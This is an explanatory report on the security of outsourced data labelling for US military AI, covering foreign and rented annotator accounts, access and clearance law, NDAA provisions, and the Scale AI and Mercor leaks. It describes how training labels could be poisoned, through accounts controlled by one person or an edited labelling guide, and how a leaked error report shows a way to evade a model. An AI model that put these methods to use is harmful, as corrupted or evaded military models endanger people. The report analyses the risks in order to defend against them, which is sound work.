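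Hovde also points to American firms with staff in China. Sapien, which began in Canada and has its headquarters in San Francisco, employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. Firms have reasons other than spying to set up there. The Chinese government offers cheap loans and office space, and some Chinese customers must use data processed on the mainland. Appen also has offices and on-site workers in China, according to Fairwork. Neither source suggests that staff there have handled US military data.

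How serious these risks are depends on what a person would need to get at in order to cause the harm.

| Possible harm | Access needed | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the military is looking for | The labelling guide or a few tasks | Any crowd worker on the job |
| Working out where an image was taken | A familiar landmark, or coordinates left in the file | Some crowd workers, especially local ones |
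| Copying most of a collection | Most of the tasks, or the complete files | Someone with many accounts, or the firm's administrators |
| Poisoning a model | Control of enough labels after review | Someone with many accounts, a reviewer or an administrator |
| Stealing an AI lab's methods | Regular contact with its engineers | The labelling firm's technical staff |
| Cutting off the supply of labels | Control of the company | Owners and senior managers |

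A single annotator in China could therefore do the first of these and perhaps the second, but most of what Hovde describes requires control of a company or a senior job in one. Her argument is stronger about owners than about annotators, and her main remedies are aimed at owners. She would require some foreign investors in labelling firms to notify the US committee that reviews foreign investment, and would have the Commerce Department block suppliers under a rival's control from sensitive work. Investors' access also varies, and a small shareholder may see no data at all. Hovde gives no example of a foreign annotator or investor stealing or poisoning military data.

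Politicians have lately worried more about American labelling firms with Chinese customers. China's six leading AI labs spend roughly $500 million a year on American data companies, according to a Forbes report cited by King in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026). The four firms named are Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, and none of them replied to the New York Post, which published King's story. Surge has also had small Army and Air Force contracts, and Mercor won a US government contract in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Forbes. Mercor has separately suffered a data breach. Representative Michael McCaul wants firms with Chinese customers to choose between the US and Chinese markets.

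The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised the same concern, as did the House's China committee in the November report that Scale's Max Fenkell was answering. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that existing law could stop these sales, and that policymakers have restricted chips while ignoring data. These arguments are mainly about helping a competitor. Selling a dataset to a Chinese lab doesn't give the lab access to anything the Pentagon has sent the seller. A customer could pressure a supplier that depended on it, but Mercor earned only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from China.

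### Rented accounts and false identities

Rules about who may label data work only if the platform knows who is doing the work, and often it doesn't. Crowd platforms pay by local rates, so an account registered in Canada can earn far more than one in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by two reporters on a 2024–2025 fellowship, describes a black market in accounts on Scale AI's Outlier platform.

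The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name. He used a residential proxy, which routes a connection through an ordinary home, to make his connection appear to come from Spain. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Outlier sent a text message to the reporters' Spanish phone, and the reporters stopped when the platform required photo identification. In a separate attempt to buy an account, they paid $100, received no account and were asked for another $50.

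They also advertised for someone to work on an account for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people in Kenya were interested. One said that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half of its earnings, and another, who called himself Mugo, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Some sharing is much more innocent, and in other kinds of online gig work, family members may take turns on one account. Whatever the motive, the customer's records identify the wrong person as the worker.

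In 2025, Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reported at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake annotator accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale had been fighting duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years and had barred users in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it looks for suspicious behaviour, but would not say directly whether it could be sure who was doing the work.

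Neither investigation found that a rented account had handled defence data. AlgorithmWatch names the US Army as a Scale customer, but the taskers it met described training chatbots and answering maths and science questions. Scale labels defence imagery at its own centre in St. Louis. The cases are mostly useful as evidence of what would happen if a military customer put its work on an open platform and relied on the platform's country filter.

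A person who controls many accounts also weakens the usual protection of spreading the work widely. Suppose a job has 1,000 equally active accounts and one person controls 40 of them, as many as Mugo said he had lost. If each image goes to one account, that person sees 4 per cent of the images and decides 4 per cent of the labels. If the platform instead sends each image to three accounts at random and takes the majority answer, the person needs at least two of the three to decide the label. The chance of that falls to about 0.5 per cent (3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the share of accounts they control). But the chance that they see the image rises to about 11.5 per cent (1 − (1 − *p*)³).

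Voting cuts the number of labels this person can corrupt by almost nine-tenths, but nearly triples the number of images they can copy. To protect against both, a platform has to detect linked accounts, which residential proxies are designed to prevent. Whether corrupting half a per cent of labels is enough for deliberate mislabelling to work depends on which labels are corrupted.

### The case for using foreign annotators

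Some of this work is very hard to do with cleared American citizens. There is little Somali data for training a model, and the language has several dialects and no settled spelling. A former Appen manager told the Bureau that the only dictionary his team could find was Italian to Somali. Ismail had grown up with the language and could follow muffled speech in it. A government that turned him away would need to find someone else who could, since a poor transcript is of little use even if a citizen wrote it.

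Nationality also doesn't reliably predict how carefully people work. Dias found that some Brazilians who checked social media posts for Meta through Appen asked ChatGPT for the answers. They earned about 10 cents a post and had to check 40 an hour, on subjects as difficult as politics and floods. Workers in any country might do the same at that speed and pay. In a Fairwork survey of 129 on-site Appen workers in the Philippines, one in five struggled to meet their targets and received reprimands when they failed.

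Hovde doesn't want to exclude foreigners. She writes that American developers need data from many places, and that foreign firms are good suppliers as long as they value their reputation more than doing their government a favour. If India's labelling industry grows, she would rather its biggest customer be the United States than China, because a big customer can insist on better security.

Splitting up recordings, like tiling images, reduces the risk further. Ismail learned very little about the project from his jumbled two-minute clips. But splitting works less well for speech than for pictures, because a transcriber has to understand what people are saying. The local knowledge that makes a foreign annotator useful may also let them recognise a voice or a street from one sentence.

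Crowd workers are therefore best used for data that the customer could accept being published, such as commercial images of common vehicles or calls recorded for a dataset. Even then, the customer should assume that the labelling guide will leak.

### Workers' consent

Workers object that they cannot agree to military work without knowing about it. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially if it is morally or politically controversial. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, said that people may find out afterwards that they have put others in danger, and then blame themselves. Hassan, who worked on Somali projects for Appen, said the company gave workers instructions but never told them where the data was going. A manager of Somali teams said one project made him feel "part of a war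 somewhere", and that he couldn't get answers about it.

Anonymous platforms raise the same problem when the work is for other governments. In 2024 the Bureau found that workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped build AI used to suppress dissent in Russia, according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*.

The companies have mostly not addressed what workers are told about the uses of the data they label. Pleskow said that customers may choose to identify themselves. In replies to SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studied the industry, Appen mentioned fair pay and counselling, and Scale said that its contributors choose when and how much they work. Fairwork reports that Appen has improved how it seeks workers' consent, so that they better understand the job's risks to them, such as the effects of viewing violent material, but these risks do not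 include how the finished data is used.

Kauffman accepts that some work has to be secret and proposes letting workers opt out. Platforms already ask workers about their phones, shopping and taste in music to decide which tasks to show them, so they could also ask who objects to weapons and surveillance projects. Platforms wouldn't have to name the customer, but they would have to label tasks as military in their own systems, and a spy with two accounts could opt out on one and see which tasks disappeared. That risk seems manageable for unclassified work, and platforms could reduce it by offering each worker only a random selection of tasks.

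An opt-out would be harder to apply to data that a company sells more than once. Appen sold a catalogue of speech and text datasets to many customers, and a worker who transcribed a call for one of them may have finished years before a military buyer appeared. To honour that worker's choice, Appen would have to keep a record of who had worked on each recording and check it before every sale.

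## Who is allowed to see the data

US law treats annotators like anyone else who handles the data, so who may do a labelling job depends on the legal status of the images or recordings. A crowd worker in Nairobi, for example, can lawfully transcribe an ordinary telephone call for an American company, but not a classified intercept. The main categories are public or commercial data, controlled unclassified information (CUI), export-controlled technical data and classified data. They overlap, since export-controlled data from the military is usually CUI as well.

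### Citizenship, US persons and clearances

Some rules depend on citizenship, and others on whether someone is a "US person", which is a wider group. Under the export rules, US persons include citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. A British engineer working in the US on a temporary visa is not a US person.

A personal security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Normally only citizens can get one. The government makes rare exceptions for foreigners with skills it urgently needs, such as speaking an unusual language, but these allow access only up to the Secret level. To see any particular secret, a person with a clearance also needs a work-related reason, known as a "need to know".

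A facility clearance lets a company hold classified contracts, and it depends on the company's owners, senior managers and security arrangements. A firm needs one to label classified images, even if its staff are all cleared veterans. Each employee who sees the images also needs a personal clearance.

Labelling firms can't hire only citizens just as a precaution. US employment law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them to. Classified work meets that condition, but export-controlled work usually doesn't, because export rules count all these people as US persons.

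### The rules for each kind of data

| Data | Who may label it | Where and on what systems | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or commercial | Anyone, within the seller's licence and US sanctions | Anywhere | Licence and contract terms |
| CUI | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a marking narrows this | Networks that meet the Pentagon's security standard | 32 CFR part 2002, defence contract clause 252.204-7012, CMMC |
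| Export-controlled | US persons, or foreigners covered by a licence or exemption | Anywhere that keeps other foreigners out | International Traffic in Arms Regulations, Export Administration Regulations |
| Classified | Cleared people with a need to know | Approved rooms and computers at a cleared company | 32 CFR part 117 |

Few legal limits apply to commercial data, so GeoHIVE could put satellite images on Mechanical Turk. A military customer can still write stricter terms into its contract, such as a ban on sending images abroad, but the firm then owes that duty only to the customer.

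Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. Under the basic federal rule, 32 CFR part 2002, an agency can share it with anyone who has a lawful government purpose, including, in principle, foreigners. Agencies can add markings that narrow the audience. "FEDCON" limits the data to federal employees and contractors, and "NOFORN" excludes everyone who is not a US citizen, including green card holders.

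Most of the other CUI rules concern computers. Defence contract clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to protect its network to a published federal standard, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties to subcontractors that handle the data. The Pentagon checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into new contracts in November 2025. At Level 2, the usual level for CUI, a firm must meet 110 requirements. One is to screen people before giving them access, but the standard doesn't specify how thoroughly. A crowd worker's own laptop would almost certainly not meet these requirements, so they largely exclude open crowd platforms even when workers' nationality is not an obstacle.

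Two sets of US export rules apply to technical data. The State Department's arms regulations cover the information needed to design, build, operate or repair military equipment, and the Commerce Department's regulations cover technology that also has civilian uses. Showing controlled data to a foreign person counts as an export under both, even if that person is in the United States. A firm then needs a licence or an exemption, and the State Department generally refuses arms licences for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

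Data may be export-controlled if it would help someone build or operate an American weapon. A radar recording may reveal how the radar works, and a labelling guide may describe how a missile's sensor distinguishes a tank from a decoy. A photograph of a Russian truck gives no such help, and it isn't controlled merely because a military camera took it. Labelling software can be controlled too. In January 2020 the Commerce Department put a temporary licence requirement on certain software for marking objects in geospatial images and training a neural network to find them.

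Classified work comes under the industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117. A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. Its key managers need clearances, and it must run a programme to detect insider threats. Each classified contract has a form, the DD 254, that states the classification level and the security requirements. Annotators must sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on approved computers in approved rooms. Much satellite and signals intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires further approval for both the person and the room.

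Labels usually take on the classification of whatever they reveal. A file with the position of every missile launcher in a secret image may be as secret as the image, even though it contains only numbers and names. None of these rules includes a test of whether the labels are correct. Individual contracts set acceptance tests for that.

### One airfield seen three ways

Suppose a labelling firm receives three views of the same foreign airfield and has to draw a box around every aircraft.

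If the seller's licence allows it, a labelling firm can send a commercial satellite image to annotators in Kenya, the Philippines or almost anywhere else. The firm should be more careful with the labelling guide. A request to draw boxes around aircraft reveals little, but a request to mark fuel stores, shelters and gaps in the fence at one named airfield may reveal a military plan. The customer could therefore mark the guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI), even though the image is for sale.

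The second is drone video that the military has marked as CUI. The firm must now keep the work on a compliant network, which in practice means doing it in the firm's own office or a similar setting. A permanent resident could label the video. The British engineer perhaps could too, provided the files contained no export-controlled details of the drone's camera. If the video carried a NOFORN marking, both would have to stop. Surveillance video from a real operation is often classified, in which case the rules for the third image apply.

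The third image comes from an American spy satellite. Only U.S. citizens with a security clearance and a need to know can label it, and they must work in an approved room at a cleared company. The aircraft may look much the same as in the commercial image, but classification mainly protects other information: the satellite's resolution, when it passed over and why the United States was looking.

Combining data can raise its classification level. A training set with one Secret image needs Secret protection as a whole. A set of unclassified images can also become classified if together they reveal something that no single image does, such as which airfields the military is watching. A project manager who assembles the full set may therefore need a clearance that annotators who see only individual images don't need.

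### Foreign owners and overseas subsidiaries

Before granting a facility clearance, the government checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under 32 CFR part 117, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if it never uses that power.

Ownership is only one source of such power. On a standard questionnaire, the company has to disclose foreign shareholdings of 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, debts to foreigners, and whether it gets at least 5 per cent of its revenue from one foreign customer or at least 30 per cent from all foreign customers combined. Mercor's share of revenue from China, 2 per cent in one quarter, would fall below both revenue thresholds if it stayed that low over a year. Reaching a threshold triggers scrutiny rather than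 automatic rejection. Officials consider who the foreign interest is, its record on espionage and technology transfer, its ties to a foreign government and how sensitive the work is.

If they find FOCI, the company can often keep its foreign investors by accepting limits on their power:

- With a board resolution, the company formally shuts a minority investor out of classified matters. This suits an investor with no right to a board seat.
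- A security control agreement allows the investor a board seat but adds cleared American directors to oversee security. It suits an investor without effective control.
- A special security agreement lets a controlling foreign owner keep a voice in the business, under tighter supervision. Access to Top Secret data or SCI may require a separate finding that it serves the national interest.
- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner hands its votes to cleared US citizens and keeps little more than the profits and a say in major decisions, such as a sale of the company.

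If a Singaporean fund owned 8 per cent of an American labelling firm and had no board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough for the firm to hold a security clearance. If the fund owned 30 per cent and had a seat, the firm would probably need a security control agreement. If the fund bought the whole company, the firm would probably need one of the two strictest arrangements. If the buyer had close ties to the Chinese government, officials could well reject all of these arrangements and refuse or suspend the clearance.

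An overseas subsidiary, such as a labelling office in Manila, doesn't usually give foreigners control of its parent firm. But the subsidiary can't hold a US facility clearance, and sending it export-controlled images is an export even though the data never leaves the company. The firm needs separate networks and accounts for its military work. It also has to check who administers them, because a technician in Manila with access to the shared file store could see far more than any annotator.

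The full FOCI process applies to classified work. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to also assess foreign control on unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, but it exempted most commercial products and services, and a firm could argue that labelling is a commercial service. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program* (1999), uses the same test for AI companies. If the Secretary of Defense issues guidance against a company under unmitigated Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control, contractors may not use its AI on defence work. The definition covers firms that provide models or applications, so a firm that sells only labels seems to fall outside it. The section's ban on DeepSeek's AI affects labelling firms more directly. They may not use a DeepSeek model to draft labels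 on a Pentagon contract unless the Secretary grants a waiver.

### Microsoft's digital escorts and the limit on cloud access

Remote technicians have already posed a security risk at the Pentagon. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's computer systems for nearly a decade. The Pentagon required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had American supervisors, called digital escorts, oversee the foreign engineers' work. The escorts often knew too little about the technology to tell what the engineers were doing.

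Microsoft said it had told the Pentagon about the programme, but senior officials said they hadn't known. The security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 mentioned neither foreign engineers nor its operations in China. After ProPublica's report, Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for this work, and in September the Pentagon barred technology suppliers from doing so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, but the Pentagon did not tell ProPublica its status. The programme created a serious opportunity for espionage, though no theft is known.

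A labelling firm could easily make the same mistake by having uncleared annotators abroad draw the boxes and one cleared American approve them. The paperwork would show an American in charge, but that person would need to know the imagery better than the annotators to catch a subtle false label, and the annotators would already have seen the images.

Congress responded with section 1692 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which restricts access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. Accounts of the final text differ on whether it bars people by citizenship or by location. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for contractors, describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even under American supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* describes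 a ban on people physically located in certain countries, and ProPublica similarly refers to anyone "based in" them.

The test seems more likely to be location than citizenship. An earlier version, Stefanik's (2025) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, used citizenship. It proposed to bar any citizen of a "foreign country of concern", and its title referred to people who were not citizens of the United States or its allies. The final title refers only to "certain individuals", which suggests that negotiators changed the test. GovWin may have missed the change, since its summary of the final section is very close to its description of the House draft in *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*.

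A Chinese citizen with a green card who labels images on a Pentagon cloud system from St. Louis would lose access under a citizenship test but keep it under a location test. The reverse would be true for a US citizen working from Shanghai. Neither test would affect most of the world's crowd workers, since Kenya, India and the Philippines are not among the countries named.

### Cleared annotators in St. Louis and Falls Church

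Scale AI's centre in St. Louis gives some idea of what a labelling workforce under these rules looks like, although almost everything public about it comes from the company. Scale AI describes hundreds of labelling specialists, most of whom came from other jobs, such as baristas, artists and nurses, and are taught by experienced analysts to read imagery. The company's *Scale STL* reports 100 million labels for the Department of Defense, more than 200 local recruits with no experience of AI, and more than 50 geospatial analysts whom Scale helped to move from the military into technology jobs.

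Scale also writes that it has helped more than 100 team members get security clearances. Its figures are undated and may not cover the same people, but they suggest that uncleared staff have done much of the centre's work, using unclassified data.

Scale AI has advertised for a *Geospatial AI Trainer (Level 3)*, a fairly senior annotator who works on site 40 hours a week. Candidates would "ideally" have an active clearance and three years' experience with imagery that includes radar. The advertisement has no citizenship requirement, and its equal-opportunity statement lists citizenship among the grounds on which Scale does not discriminate. Scale can apparently hire someone for unclassified work and apply for a clearance later, if the person is eligible.

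Much of the cost of classified labelling comes from security administration. Scale AI's *Industrial Security Specialist* describes a job that involves submitting background investigations, briefing cleared staff, carrying out inspections, reporting security violations and making sure contracts have a proper DD 254. The pay in St. Louis is $89,600 to $112,000 a year. A firm needs people like this whether it has 20 cleared annotators or 200, which makes classified work expensive for small firms.

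Enabled Intelligence has a simpler arrangement, because it says its in-house workforce is made up entirely of US citizens. Any of its annotators can therefore handle NOFORN or export-controlled data, subject to the other rules, and the company can put any of them forward for a clearance. Citizenship alone doesn't give them one, so any of the many people hired in late 2025 who lacked a clearance could not have started on classified images until they received it.

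The wait for a clearance has often been several months for Secret in recent years and more than half a year for Top Secret, although the government can grant interim access sooner. Suppose a firm needs 100 cleared annotators, loses a quarter of them each year and waits eight months for each replacement's clearance. At any time, it will have about 17 recruits waiting (25 × 8/12). If each costs $60,000 a year, the firm spends about $1 million a year on people who can't yet do the job they were hired for. It can recover some of this by having them label commercial images, if it has enough unclassified work.

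Hiring people who already have clearances avoids the wait, but few of them can also read radar imagery, and NGA and its other contractors want those people too. Former baristas are much easier to find, and Scale's experience suggests that they can learn, though the company hasn't published figures comparing their accuracy with that of professional analysts.

The drawbacks of using only cleared annotators are unavoidable for secret images. They are harder to justify when a customer demands clearance for commercial images of ordinary trucks, because the smaller pool of workers leaves fewer people to review each label. A sensible compromise would be to train a model first on unclassified images labelled by a large workforce, then have a small cleared team label the classified images the model still gets wrong.

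### What Congress has ordered on AI security

Two sections of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with the security of military AI more directly. The broader one, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework must address data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, along with tampering and the theft or exposure of data. It covers "data used in the development" of an AI system, which would include labelled training sets. A firm that labels data under a Pentagon contract is therefore probably covered even if it never builds a model.

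The section is weaker on annotators. Its reference to insider threats covers the "workforce of the Department of Defense" but doesn't mention contractors' employees. The Pentagon could add them, because the list of risks is not exhaustive. The section's duties fall on firms that have an agreement with the department. Whether those duties extend to a subcontractor in another country depends on how the Pentagon writes the contract clause. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) predicts that the requirements will extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do.

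The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems and weigh security against slower development. Labelling for older, simpler models may therefore get low priority. A small model that finds aircraft is less capable than a leading chatbot, but an error in its labels could matter more if its detections are used for targeting.

The companion section, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover threats such as supply chain attacks, model tampering and data leakage, and set standards for testing and auditing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning among this section's requirements, but the term appears only in section 1513. A poisoned training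 set from a supplier would surely count as a supply chain attack. Section 1512 also required the Secretary to review the department's AI security and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

How much of this the Pentagon had done by December 2026 is unclear. Section 1513 requires an update to Congress, also by 16 June, but sets no deadline for the framework. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish its reports. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed the act that July in *The NDAA* and still described the framework as something to watch for. They did not report whether Congress had received the update. They pointed to a January memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and expected the Pentagon to favour speed when it conflicted with security.

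Next year's legislation seems to contain little on labelling. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) both came out of committee on 15 June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the AI provisions lists security standards for AI agents and grants to help small firms pay for CMMC Level 2, which could help a small labelling company. It doesn't mention labels or annotators. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, through which the Pentagon might learn of a corrupted dataset. Summaries leave out much of long bills, so the full text may still include a clause on labelling.

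### Labels from before the contract

The access rules cover data that the government supplies or pays for, which leaves out many of the labels that shape a military model. Developers usually start with an image model that has already learned general visual features from a large public collection, such as ImageNet. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk sorted ImageNet's photographs into categories. Even if a firm uses only cleared citizens to label its military images, much of what the model has learned could still come from labels made by anonymous workers.

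The same is true of commercial chatbots, whose developers have used ratings from contractors in many countries. When the Pentagon buys such a model, it can control who works on the government's version but can't vet the people who trained the original. Section 1513 could in principle cover this older data, because its definition includes data used to develop any AI system the department acquires. But a developer may not have recorded who made each label, and a vendor that bought its labels from a crowd platform may never have known. Strictly requiring these records could exclude most of the best commercial models, which is hard to reconcile with the act's instruction to consider the cost of delay.

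Unclassified research data is another gap, because export rules generally exempt published information and researchers need to share datasets so that others can check their results. Once a dataset such as xView is public, anyone can study what a model trained on it has learned to recognise, and anyone can change some labels and post the altered copy elsewhere. A laboratory that downloads the altered copy breaks no access rule. To detect the change, it would have to compare its files with the original publisher's, which is easy only if the publisher has posted a digital fingerprint of the dataset.

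## Leaks from labelling companies

The access rules mostly protect the images and recordings that a customer supplies. But a labelling firm also holds the labelling guide, lists of tasks, error reports and records about its workers, and a leak of these can do harm even if the customer's images and recordings stay safe. Scale AI left many such documents open to the public until June 2025, and hackers stole data from Mercor in March 2026. The customers known to be affected were commercial AI developers, and nobody has reported finding military data in either leak.

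### What a labelling guide reveals

Suppose a navy hires a firm to label radar recordings of a coastline so that a model can learn to pick out boats. The extracts below come from an invented guide.

| Entry in the guide | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Classes: fishing boat, ferry, cargo ship, patrol boat, uncrewed boat type A, uncrewed boat type B | The navy is worried about uncrewed boats and knows of two types |
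| Do not label boats under six metres long beyond 15 kilometres | At that range the radar can't reliably tell small boats from waves |
| Site 2 supplies 70 per cent of recordings. Ignore echoes from its wind farm | The navy is mostly watching one stretch of coast, near a wind farm |
| Urgent: recheck uncrewed boats within 200 metres of a ferry. The model misses most of them | An uncrewed boat can hide beside a ferry |

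The last entry is probably the most useful to an enemy, because it describes a method that the navy's own tests have confirmed gets past the model. The navy can correct that weakness by retraining the model, but the limit in the second entry comes from the radar, which the navy may keep for decades.

The task queue, which lists the recordings waiting for annotators, can also suggest when an operation may happen. If the queue for site 2 grows from 200 recordings a week to 2,000, the navy may be preparing an operation there or just clearing a backlog, so an enemy would want other evidence.

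An enemy could guess some of this without a leak, since uncrewed boats are an obvious threat and the radar's manufacturer may advertise its range. Error reports are much harder to guess, because only people who have tested the model know where it fails. The navy could pad the list with classes it doesn't need, though it would have to pay for the extra labels.

### How harmless details combine

The navy in this example has replaced place names with numbers, but that may not hide the places for long. Suppose an enemy starts with 1,000 harbours that could be site 2. The enemy learns from the guide that the site has a wind farm nearby and a ferry, and from an annotator's question in the project's chat channel that it has a sandbank that appears only at low tide. If one harbour in ten has each feature and the features are independent, the first leaves 100 harbours, the second ten and the third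 one.

Real features often occur together. Busy coasts, for example, tend to have both ferries and wind farms, so each clue would narrow the list by less. But a real project produces far more than three clues. The person who wrote the guide and the annotator who asked about the sandbank each disclosed something trivial, and neither could easily have seen what the other's detail would add.

Codenames have a similar weakness. If one file links a codename to a customer, an outsider can identify the customer in every other file that uses the codename.

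### Scale AI's public documents

Scale AI ran projects for clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages. They covered work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Scale was labelling data for Maven at the time, but accounts of the leak mention no defence material.

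Much of the content resembled the invented guide. At least seven confidential manuals described problems with Google's chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. The xAI documents described at least ten projects, including one with 700 prompts meant to improve conversation. Meta's files included labelled audio clips, so the leak exposed some training data as well as instructions. Scale had tried to disguise its clients, but some of the Google files still carried Google's branding.

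Other documents exposed thousands of Scale's contractors. Spreadsheets listed their personal email addresses beside ratings such as "high quality" and "cheating", and some files recorded pay disputes or named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. A foreign intelligence service with a similar list of military annotators would know whom to approach, starting with those who had a grievance.

A Google Doc that anyone with the link can open may leak even if nobody could guess the link, because people forward links and Google Search can index the document if its link becomes discoverable on the public web. Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in “anyone with the link” Google Docs* (2026) describes how a contractor for a small company, Pageloot, stored login details in such a document. One of the company's developers later found them through Google's autocomplete. Malwarebytes also cites a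 scan of about 6.5 million Google Drive files, of which 0.5 per cent, or more than 30,000, were fully public.

Anyone with the link could also edit some of Scale's 85 documents, although Malwarebytes wrongly implies that all of them were editable. This makes the leak a threat to integrity as well as confidentiality. In the radar guide, an intruder could change "15 kilometres" to "5 kilometres". Honest annotators would then stop labelling small boats between 5 and 15 kilometres away, and the model would learn to treat those boats as waves. The annotators would have no reason to suspect the change, and reviewers would approve the labels because they check them against the same guide. One edit could therefore do more damage than a dishonest annotator.

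An intruder could also edit the spreadsheets, perhaps to change an annotator's rating from "cheating" to "high quality". Nobody has reported such tampering at Scale. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so the company could have reversed a malicious edit if someone had noticed it. A safer arrangement is to let only two or three people edit the guide, have a second person approve each change, and keep a dated master copy elsewhere for comparison.

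After the report, Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages. That should prevent new public links, but Scale can't recover copies that outsiders have already made. It isn't known whether Scale's defence teams also used public links. The access rules would have forbidden public links to controlled or classified material, but not to an ordinary guide to labelling commercial images.

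### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data for AI developers. The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their code.

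The altered versions searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials on the computers that installed them, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Companies whose systems automatically installed the newest version were at risk, while those that always installed one fixed, older version were safe. Some of the companies at risk may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because other programs install it as a component.

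The attackers then used stolen credentials to get into Mercor. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) says they reportedly used a login for the company's VPN, which lets staff connect to its network remotely. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. Hartman cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that the group tests stolen credentials automatically and starts exploring a victim's cloud systems within 24 hours of finding ones that work.

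Mercor told its staff about the incident on 31 March. That week, a group calling itself Lapsus$ offered for sale what it said was Mercor's data. Lapsus$ is the name of a well-known extortion gang, but an analyst quoted in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) saw nothing connecting the seller to that gang.

Mercor reported its findings on 25 June in a public statement (Mercor, 2026) and in letters to affected workers. The letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), confirms that an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The public statement describes the losses in general terms, and the thieves claim much more than Mercor confirmed.

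| | What Mercor confirmed | What the thieves claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | Data downloaded, no figure given | About four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code |
| Workers' data | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database, plus interview videos and passports |
| Customers' data | A "very limited" impact | Samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets |

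The thieves had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to sell the data, and Mercor had a reason to play down the loss. Four terabytes is at least possible, since copying that much in six days takes an average of about 62 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for a cloud system. Fortune (2026) later gave four terabytes as an estimate, but Mercor has not confirmed it.

Some of the accounts that seem to conflict may be compatible. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1 per cent of Mercor's experts, so the company could call them a very limited subset. A "very limited" impact on customers also means that there was some impact. Mercor said it had given each customer the findings about that customer, but it hasn't published them.

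Mercor's customers were mainly worried that their methods would be exposed. The Next Web points to rules for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies, which are harder for a competitor to reproduce than a single dataset. Because Mercor worked for several competing labs, one theft could have exposed the methods of all of them. A firm that labels for many military programmes presents the same risk, because its labelling guides would show an enemy what several agencies are looking for. WIRED noted that it was unclear whether the Mercor data would help a competitor much.

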